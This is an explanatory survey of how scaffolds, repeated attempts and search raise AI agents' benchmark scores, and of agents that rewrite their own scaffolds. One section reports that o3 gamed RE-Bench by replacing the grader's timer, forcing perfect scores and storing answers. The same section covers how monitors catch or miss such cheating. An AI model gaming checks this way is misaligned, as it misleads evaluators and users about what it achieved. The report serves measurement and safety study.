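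Keeping the best version can also matter within a run. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests agents on research into training data for language models. In 23 cases, an agent kept working after it had produced its best candidate. Its last candidate was worse than its best in 18 of these cases and equal to it in the other five. A scaffold that submits the last candidate would have lost part of the gain in those 18 cases. It could have avoided the loss by saving every candidate with its score and submitting the best one.

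### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt's success probability p is 0.2 on every task, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so pass@8 is 83%. If p is instead 0.4 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average success rate is still 20%, but pass@8 falls to 49% because eight attempts solve 98% of the first half and none of the second.

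| Attempts per task | p = 0.2 on every task | p = 0.4 on half, 0 on the rest | p = 1 on a fifth, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% | 20% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% | 20% |

The 20% alone doesn't determine which column applies. The first column is the most favourable case. Each additional attempt adds less than the one before, so when success rates are unequal, attempts are wasted on tasks that the model would have solved anyway. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so its average over tasks can't exceed its value at the average p.

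Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. If SWE-agent had had the same 18% chance of resolving every SWE-bench Lite task, six runs should have resolved about 70% of the tasks at least once, almost four times the single-run average. Yang and colleagues' six runs actually resolved 32.67%, nearly double the average.

This shortfall arises because a task that is hard for a model is hard on every attempt, so the runs fail together. People sometimes describe this as a lack of independence between attempts, but the random choices in runs that start afresh on a given task are usually independent. Attempts become dependent when a scaffold passes information from one to the next. This can help, if the agent learns what to avoid, or hurt, if it keeps returning to the same bad idea.

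A better method is to estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average over the tasks. If a researcher makes n runs on a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in eight runs, pass@4 is 79%. The method gives an unbiased estimate, but only for k up to n.

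Going beyond that number requires a guess about the tasks that the model never solved. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task. If all eight runs fail, the true success rate could be zero, in which case extra attempts are useless. But a model with a 10% success rate would also fail all eight runs 43% of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A tester estimating what a user could achieve with a thousand attempts has to make far more than eight runs or accept a very wide range of estimates.

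The same formula works for continuous scores if "success" means scoring above a chosen target. Raising the target lowers p, so reaching it takes more attempts. How fast the best score rises with more attempts depends on how often the model produces an exceptionally good result. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight attempts is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and quadrupling the attempts to 32 raises that only to 2.1.

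### Whether benchmarks allow enough labour

The rising RE-Bench scores led joelbkr to argue that many benchmarks understate what AI can do because they allow it too little work. In joelbkr's view, a benchmark allows enough work if the agent can keep using tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would for the same job.

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a base language model through further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better. Even a full ten-hour run would cost far less than the professional training used for comparison. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems. Its creator estimates that each would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while an agent's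 run costs at most a few dollars. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, gave its human participants four times as much time as its agents.

A company that would pay an engineer $300 for a result has no reason to stop an agent at $3 if another $20 would produce the same result. Where the score is visible, a simple outer program can use that money to run fresh attempts.

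The evidence on longer single runs is weaker. On PostTrainBench, agents may have chosen to continue because they were already doing well, so forcing the others to work longer might help less than the correlation between run length and score suggests. METR also saw almost no change when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a larger token budget in Claude Code. More labour seems to help most when it goes into fresh attempts or when the agent can make steady use of feedback. joelbkr acknowledges that METR does not know what the limits are, and names large, divisible software projects and cheap machine learning experiments as the most promising cases. A reader commented on the post that the returns to methods such as best-of-k are probably somewhat worse than logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of attempts would add less than the last.

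### Research without a cheap, reliable score

Much research has no easily computed, reliable score like the ones on RE-Bench. For example, a scientist can't run a scoring function to choose between two explanations of a result or to decide which question is worth a year's work.

Even research with a numerical result can be expensive to score. In *RSIBench-Data*, evaluating an idea involves training a model on data the agent prepared. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex spent $300 on training a model that scored 9% on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code spent nearly nine hours and $157 to reach 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Repeating such a project eight times would cost between $1,000 and $2,500. A large laboratory can afford that for a small model, but the cost of each attempt grows with the model's size.

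A score can also be easy to obtain but unreliable. In *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, the agent sees its results on validation data throughout its search. When it runs out of steps, the software takes the version with the best validation score and grades it once on test data the agent has never seen. An agent that keeps the best of many versions may be choosing one that scored well on the validation data partly by luck.

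When validation scores are noisy, the attempt with the highest score tends to look better than it is. Suppose that the true quality of an agent's attempts has a standard deviation of one point, and that the validation score adds random error of the same size. If both follow bell curves, the top-scoring of eight attempts will, on average, appear to be 2.0 points above the mean but will actually be only 1.0 point above it. With a perfect measurement, the selected attempt would be 1.4 points above the mean. If all eight attempts were equally good, the entire apparent gain would come from measurement error.

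So best-of-k gains should shrink gradually as the score becomes noisier, and disappear only when the score carries no useful information. Some important parts of AI development have fairly reliable scores. As METR points out in its report on reward hacking, AI researchers can measure things like a program's running time or a model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Faster training code is valuable in itself, and engineers can verify the speedup in minutes. RE-Bench is therefore decent evidence about this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about how well an AI system can run a research programme.

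### Cheating and the best attempt

Another problem with a visible score is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scoring code or the task setup. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that did this. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before release, the cheating was concentrated in three of the RE-Bench environments.

| Environment | Runs with reward hacking | Share | Example |
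|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% | Replacing the grader's timer |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | 43% | Making the evaluator always return a perfect score |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 100% | Storing the answer in advance so that the script seems fast |
| All RE-Bench runs counted | 39 of 128 | 30% | |

METR left one environment out of this count. Its task allows only a few of the operations in the machine learning library PyTorch, and the models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

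In one kernel run, o3 searched the running program for the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation needed to time work on the GPU. The kernel therefore appeared to produce a correct result almost instantly, without computing it.

On HCAST, a broader set of METR's software tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function. The harder tasks and different scaffolds may also have contributed.

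Best-of-k makes this worse because it selects the run with the highest score, which is often a successful cheat. At the rate METR found for Optimize a Kernel, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight independent runs will include an attempt to cheat. Many of these attempts fail, so the chance that a false score is selected is lower. Still, a tester who looks only at the selected run will encounter cheating much more often than one who looks at a random run.

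METR excludes the successful hacks it finds from the scores it reports. To find them, it inspected unusually high scores by hand and, on HCAST, had another model read the records. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two cases of cheating, the model's review found two more, and the manual check found one other. Because each method missed cases, METR concludes that its counts of cheating may be significantly too low. These cases also show that one of the models in the early RE-Bench experiments was already cheating, though on a small scale.

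Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR tried five prompts on Optimize LLM Foundry, with 20 runs each, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. The rate was 80% with both the original prompt and "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when METR asked for methods that the designer probably intended, and 70% when the prompt presented the work as part of Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, these differences could all be due to chance.

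The engineer who repeated the experiment had more success by threatening to disqualify the model for any cheating. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original instructions, and kept cheating when told that it couldn't just copy the reference model. After the engineer added a sentence with the threat, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. The drop is unlikely to be luck, although the engineer tried several prompts and used another language model, tested on only a few examples, to identify the cheating. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 cheated again.

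This matters for measuring ability as well as honesty. If a model cheats in every run, its results don't show how fast it could have made the script legitimately. Excluding those runs could understate its ability, while including them would overstate it. In the replication, adding one sentence to the scaffold produced seven real attempts, which is a useful gain in elicitation. A user who needs faster training code has good reason to look for such a sentence, because a stored answer is useless outside the test.

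### Newer models compared with more attempts

RE-Bench scores have risen sharply since 2024, mostly because of new models. METR has made its run data public, most recently with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses those data to calculate each model's pass rate, the share of its runs that passed. The last column below shows the highest pass@8 that this rate allows, calculated by assuming that every environment is equally difficult for the model.

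| Model | Runs passed | Highest possible pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.2% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% | 24% |
| o3 | 19.3% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% | Over 99% |

The true pass@8 figures are probably well below these limits, because seven environments this varied are unlikely to be equally difficult. The pass rates are also uncertain, because they come from only seven environments with a limited number of runs in each.

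Average scores compress the differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed fewer runs than its predecessor, but *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives the two models similar average scores on RE-Bench, about 0.24 for the newer one. A pass rate counts a near miss the same as a complete failure. Newer models also don't always do better. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of its runs, a smaller share than GPT-5.

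The table still allows a rough comparison between running more attempts and waiting for a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about seventeen months after o1-preview. To match Opus 4.6's single-run pass rate through repetition, o1-preview would need more than 300 attempts per environment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 38, even if all seven environments were equally difficult. If either model had no chance of passing in one environment, no number of attempts would be enough.

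Some of the rise from model to model may come from scaffolds. METR changed its scaffolds over this period, and Epoch AI notes that o1-preview used a slightly modified version of the standard scaffold. But neither METR's scaffolds nor commercial products showed a clear advantage when they were swapped, so a change of scaffold is unlikely to explain an increase from 1% to 97%. Some of the rise may also come from models' familiarity with the tasks, which METR has published.

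Google DeepMind reports average normalised scores, which are not comparable with pass rates. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro improved on the Gemini 2.5 models, especially in Optimize LLM Foundry and an environment about scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with size and data. The later model card gives averages of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind obtained the higher score in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to answer, so the gain can't be credited to the new weights alone.

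More attempts can still help a mid-range model considerably. GPT-5 passed 38% of single runs, and three attempts could raise that to as much as 76% if the environments were equally difficult. Reporting only the single-run rate could greatly understate what the same model can achieve with repeated attempts. Three attempts could add barely two percentage points for o1-preview, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost nothing left to gain by this measure. The benefit of repeated attempts therefore changes as models improve on a benchmark. It is small while the tasks are far out of reach, largest when a model succeeds occasionally, and small again once a single run usually works.

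## Search scaffolds on machine learning competitions and paper replication

A search scaffold makes many attempts at a task and builds new attempts on the best earlier ones, whereas every run in a best-of-k experiment starts from scratch. On machine learning competitions, newer search scaffolds have raised the scores of some unchanged models by more than most scaffold swaps did on SWE-bench. But search, like best-of-k, requires a score for every attempt.

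### How AIDE searches for a better program

The best-known search scaffold is AIDE, from the start-up Weco AI. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AIDE* as a tree search over programs. Each node is a complete Python script, and each branch leads from a script to a changed version. The model writes the code, while a fixed rule determines which script it works on next.

AIDE first has the model draft several different scripts. It runs each one and records its score, or the error message if it crashed. Once it has enough drafts, it has the model debug a crashed script, up to a set number of times. If there is nothing left to debug, it has the model make exactly one improvement to the best script so far, so that the new score shows whether the change helped. When time runs out, it submits the script with the best score. Throughout, AIDE gives the model only the current script,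 a short description of the data and a summary of earlier attempts.

One of Weco's test tasks, from the data science competition site Kaggle, is to predict how many bicycles a city's residents will rent each hour. The training data cover the first 19 days of each month for two years, and the test covers the remaining days. The score is a logarithmic measure of error, so lower is better.

This invented example shows how AIDE's rules would work on this task. Suppose the model drafts three scripts. A linear model has an error of 1.0 and a random forest has an error of 0.50. The third script crashes because it uses the columns for casual and registered riders, which the test file doesn't contain. AIDE sends the model the error message, and the model removes the two columns. The repaired script has an error of 0.45, the best so far, so AIDE prompts the model for one improvement to it. The model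 switches to predicting the logarithm of the rentals, which lowers the error to 0.38. Its next change raises the error to 0.41, so AIDE goes back to the 0.38 script and prompts the model for a different change.

AIDE can't see the test answers, so these scores come from training data that the script sets aside for validation. A script that sets aside random hours trains on the hours just before and after them, which makes prediction easier than on the real test. Its validation score will be too high, and the search may follow the wrong branch.

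In February 2024, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo placed 262nd of 3,243 teams in the real bicycle competition. That was its best result among 16 fairly simple competitions, in which it beat 51% of the human competitors on average.

### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested AIDE on a harder set of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. The main score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human competitors, which in a large competition means finishing in the top 10%.

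They ran GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB.

| Scaffold | Valid submissions | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |

AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands with almost the same share of valid submissions. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told the model to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE instead keeps prompting the model for improvements until the time is up or it has tried 500 scripts. Much of its lead may therefore come from running longer rather than from its tree search, and a simple loop that kept restarting OpenHands might have closed part of the gap.

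More attempts also raised scores. With AIDE, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If every competition had been equally hard for the model, eight attempts would have raised the score to 77%. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single-attempt score. These pass@k figures assume a perfect method for selecting the best attempt.

GPT-4o gained less from a longer search than from repeated runs. When Chan and colleagues allowed 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, compared with 17.0% for six separate 24-hour runs. The medal count sometimes fell during the long run because AIDE replaced a medal-winning script with a worse one that it wrongly rated higher.

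AIDE's advantage looks largest next to a model with no scaffold because that weak baseline inflates the gain, as keyword retrieval does on SWE-bench. On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions in MLE-bench, Jiang and colleagues report that o1-preview won medals 7.6% of the time alone and 36.4% of the time with AIDE.

### Better prompts, better search or better hardware

A search scaffold has two main parts. The search policy picks the next script to work on, and the operators are the prompts and procedures for drafting, debugging and improving scripts. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta varied the two separately on MLE-bench Lite. They kept the model fixed, mainly using DeepSeek R1.

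AIDE's policy is greedy, since it always improves the best script. Toledo and colleagues replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends time on branches it has explored less. At each fork, this method follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average score found along the branch, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the fork. The second term is large for neglected branches, and the constant c sets how much that matters. With AIDE's operators, changing c between 0 and 0.75 made almost no difference. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of scripts and replaces the weakest, didn't help either.

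Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators to request simple solutions first and more complex ones later. When the model drafts or improves a script, the new operators show it only the other attempts made from the same starting point, which encourages variety. When it debugs, they show it the whole chain of earlier fixes so that it doesn't undo them. Under the same greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding Monte Carlo tree search produced a smaller gain, to about 47%.

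Changing the environment made a bigger difference than either. AIDE with o1-preview won medals 35.2% of the time in OpenAI's tests and 45.9% of the time in AIRA-dojo, Meta's software for running these agents. Toledo and colleagues credit the software, but they also gave the agent an H200 GPU, which is much more powerful than the A10 OpenAI used. A developer could underestimate a model by testing it on modest hardware, just as it could by using a poor scaffold.

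The agents also lost medals when selecting which script to submit. Picking the final script by its hidden test score instead of its validation score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 12 percentage points. With up to 90 hours, the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at a medal rate of about 53% and then declined, while its validation scores kept rising.

Toledo and colleagues call this overfitting. *AIRA2* (2026), a later paper from Meta, attributes it to noise in the scoring. It describes a scaffold with a more consistent evaluation procedure, several GPUs working in parallel and operators that can debug interactively. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, the scaffold's average percentile rank was 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, compared with 72.7% for the strongest baseline. That lead is hard to explain by better search alone because the scaffold also used extra GPUs, but the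 slight rise after 24 hours fits the idea that more reliable scoring lets a long search keep improving.

Search helped more on a task scored by running time. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) presents a scaffold called MLEvolver, which won medals in 16 of the 22 Lite competitions, compared with 13 for AIDE. On KernelBench, which asks for faster GPU programs, MLEvolver at least doubled the speed on 31 of 50 problems, more than twice as many as AIDE.

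### Newer scaffolds and newer models

The official leaderboard, *mle bench*, allows some comparisons over time. The table pairs entries that used the same model on all 75 competitions and were given the same number of hours to run.

| Model | Earlier entry | Later entry | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, October 2024: 17.1% | R&D-Agent, May 2025: 22.4% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | ML-Master, June 2025: 29.3% | InternAgent, September 2025: 36.4% | 7.1 |
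| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, October 2025: 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, December 2025: 59.6% | 16.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain came over eleven weeks and is far larger than the variation between runs, which is about one point. This is one of the clearest cases of a new scaffold improving the score of an unchanged model. But Famou-Agent's code has not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from better search, better hardware or knowledge about Kaggle written into the scaffold.

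ML-Master 2.0, the successor to ML-Master, prepares by working through 407 other Kaggle competitions, according to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026). This is a legitimate way to improve an agent, and a user could do the same, but few research problems come with that many similar solved examples.

The effect of a newer model is easy to mistake for that of a better scaffold. ML-Master 2.0 scored 56.4%, nearly double its predecessor's score, but it used a newer DeepSeek model and had 24 hours instead of 12. R&D-Agent's score rose from 22.4% to 35.1%, but it also switched from o1-preview to GPT-5.

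*MARS* (2026) gives a better measure of what a new model adds, because it reports scores for two models in Meta's AIRA-dojo. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 40.9% of attempts on Lite competitions and 16.7% on medium-complexity ones, while Gemini 3 Pro won them in 56.1% and 29.8%. In Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and 57.9%. If the hardware was similar, switching from AIRA-dojo to Famou-Agent 2.0 raised the medal rate more than twice as much as moving to the next model. On SWE-bench, by contrast, new models accounted for more of the gain across model generations than scaffolds did.

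The highest score on the leaderboard in February 2026 was 77.8%, from Disarray, a system that combined four models. LoongFlow was second with 62.7%. The makers of both systems acknowledged using leaked test labels. In one competition, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data naming the giver reveals the answer. The benchmark's maintainers list four competitions with such leaks. Those four could add at most 5.3 points to a score, so they can't account for all of Disarray's lead.

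The best entries without an acknowledged leak were MLEvolve (a different system from MLEvolver) and PiEvolve, both at 61.3%. MLEvolve ran Gemini 3 Pro for 12 hours per task, and *MLEvolve* (2026) gives its limits as 500 search steps and three parallel branches. PiEvolve, which mainly used the same model, took 24 hours. It had scored 52.0% after 12 hours, so doubling the time added about nine points.

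### A scaffold that helped o1 and hurt Claude

The replication benchmark *PaperBench* (2025) covers 20 AI research papers. As *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, the original authors helped write a rubric that divides each replication into many small pass-or-fail requirements. A language model grades these and combines the grades into a weighted score. A cheaper version of the benchmark checks only the code, without running it or comparing the results.

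PaperBench tested several models in a basic scaffold and in an iterative one, which prompts the model to keep working in small steps. The detailed results give three scores per agent. The first, apparently for writing the required code, changed the most between scaffolds.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Iterative scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 19.5% | 43.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 27.5% |

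The standard errors are all below two points, so the iterative scaffold clearly helped o1 and hurt Claude. The most likely reason is that o1 stopped too soon when left to decide, as GPT-4o did in OpenHands and MLAB. Prompting it to continue would fix that. A model that already kept going would gain little, and could score lower with instructions better suited to OpenAI's models. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because the two scaffolds may differ in other ways that matter.

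Claude scored well above o1 with the basic scaffold but well below it with the iterative scaffold, so anyone who tested with only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the models.

With either scaffold, agents had little success beyond writing code. None scored above 8% on the other two measures, which seem to cover running the code and matching the paper's results. Giving o1 36 hours left its code score almost unchanged, at 42.4%.

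### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents only a question, whereas PaperBench specifies what to build and Kaggle specifies what to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model is used to. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

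Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and internet access. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did not get stuck on technical errors, although most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected them to.

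The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal would work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

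Search could correct some of this behaviour. AIDE makes several drafts before it improves any of them, can return to an earlier draft, and keeps working until time runs out. Kirgis and colleagues tried a milder form of this by prohibiting the agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but another copy of the model could waive the rule. A stricter scaffold could force an agent to keep three research directions open for two days.

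The search would then have to decide which direction was best. AIDE can drop a bad script because the validation score is roughly right, but the agents' own small experiments gave misleading results about which ideas were worth pursuing. A search guided by those results would have dropped the same good ideas that the agents did. Running more badly designed experiments wouldn't fix this, because it takes judgement to design one that can settle a question.

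AI reviewers might provide the missing score. The agents sent their drafts to a copy of the model acting as a reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive fast progress. But both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether this reviewer would recognise a good one, and a search can't use a reviewer that rejects everything to tell which drafts are better.

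Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw was probably not the only cause. But both scaffolds were general-purpose, and nobody had spent months tuning them for research as teams have for Kaggle. The sample is also tiny. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. The study is good evidence that strong engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but we can learn little from it about how much a purpose-built scaffold could help.

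### How close these tests come to real research

Chan and colleagues chose competitions that require everyday skills of machine learning engineers, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and working out why a model performs badly. They acknowledge that Kaggle also provides a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success, which AI researchers often have to find for themselves. PaperBench requires more independent work, but the paper being replicated already specifies the research question and the experiments needed to answer it.

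Experiments also differ in cost. An agent that tries 500 scripts in 24 hours on MLE-bench spends less than three minutes on each, on average. In *RSIBench-Data*, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $300 on training one model. At that price, 500 attempts would cost $150,000, so an agent would have to predict which few ideas are worth testing. MLE-bench rewards that skill only weakly, because testing a bad idea takes just a few minutes.

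Researchers can also do the difficult parts themselves. A team might choose the question, build a small, cheap version of the experiment, decide how to score it, and leave an agent to search overnight. With this division of work, a better search scaffold could make a released model considerably more useful without making it an independent researcher. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of improving well-defined measures and how much depends on open-ended research.

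## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own scaffolds

AIDE improves a program by changing it, scoring the result and building on the best version. A scaffold is also a program with a measurable score, so an agent can improve its own scaffold in much the same way. In experiments since 2025, agents have done this without changing their models' weights. The largest gains came from searches that started with very poor scaffolds and ended near the level that human programmers had already reached with the same model. Searches that started with a good scaffold usually added only a few points.

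### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a change to a coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change on a benchmark instead. Their system, the DGM, began with one simple agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had a Bash tool and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The DGM then went through the following steps to produce each of 80 new agents:

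1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a GitHub issue.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the agent can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then scores above 40% and ranks among the best two so far, it attempts another 140.
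5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is its score and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. A new agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a new agent that scores 20%. Once it has produced nine working agents, its chance is about the same as the weaker agent's. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one early success.

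*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. In the DGM, only Σ changes. An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but it can't alter the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

The best agent scored 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the first. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, so the tests probably made up most of the cost. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

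### How much of the rise was catching up

The DGM's first agent scored 29 points lower than Anthropic's similarly simple two-tool scaffold, which scored 49.0% with the same model weights, so the agent's design greatly lowered the model's score. Its editor is a likely reason, since removing the edit command lowered SWE-agent's score more than any other change did.

The DGM also arrived at improvements similar to features that SWE-agent, Agentless and several leaderboard systems had already used. It added line-by-line viewing and an edit command that replaces a chosen passage, and later had the agent make several attempts and use another model call to pick the best.

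Zhang and colleagues call the DGM's final score comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a summary posted on Hugging Face, identifies that agent as OpenHands, which scored 53.0%. OpenHands had reached that score about seven months before the DGM paper appeared. CodeMonkeys (57.4%) and CodeStory (62.2%) are a fairer comparison because they make several attempts, as the DGM's best agent does. The test sets differ, but nothing suggests that the DGM got better performance from the model than scaffolds written by people had.

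A test with a newer model also suggests that the DGM's large gain was due more to its weak first scaffold than to its search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19.0% in that scaffold, slightly less than its predecessor, but later scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which has no editor. In the DGM's best scaffold, it reached 59.5%, a gain of 40 points over the first scaffold and close to the 60.6% that OpenHands got with one attempt. The search had produced a good general scaffold that worked for a model not used in the search.

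### What the DGM's ablations and transfer tests found

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts of the method removed on SWE-bench Verified and 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still changed the scaffold, but o3-mini solved the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
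| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. The other 11 are the main evidence that an agent gets better at improving itself. The full DGM also produced working agents 51.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. However, that first agent was a poor one that could only overwrite whole files. A good human-written agent might have made the changes just as well, in which case the advantage would come from using a competent agent to make them rather than from self-improvement.

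These differences are also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full SWE-bench run cost about $10,000, more than twice as much as either of the two main ablations.

The Polyglot results show how picking the best of many agents can inflate a score. The chosen agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

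Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score and almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The prompt for o1 had included the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could have proposed changes that helped only with those tests. Such changes would not have produced this gain on Polyglot, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of them when they inspected the code.

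Gains did not always carry over between models. The scaffold developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Polyglot score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one point are weak support. The two Claude models apparently had few of the problems that the search had fixed for o3-mini.

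### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), published a month before the DGM paper, reported a similar rise from a simpler loop. The best version so far of its agent, SICA, always writes the next one. SICA mainly ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini handling some of the reasoning.

SICA ranks its versions by a rating based half on benchmark score, a quarter on cost and a quarter on time. If an attempt reaches five minutes, the software stops it and halves its rating. The penalties for cost and time suit someone building a tool for daily use, but a developer who cares only about what a model can do would drop them.

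SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over fifteen rounds, which cost about $7,000. The first version already had several subagents and a monitoring program that watched for loops, but it had to overwrite whole files to edit them. Early on, it wrote itself better editing tools. In the ninth round, it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name, and its score reached 47%.

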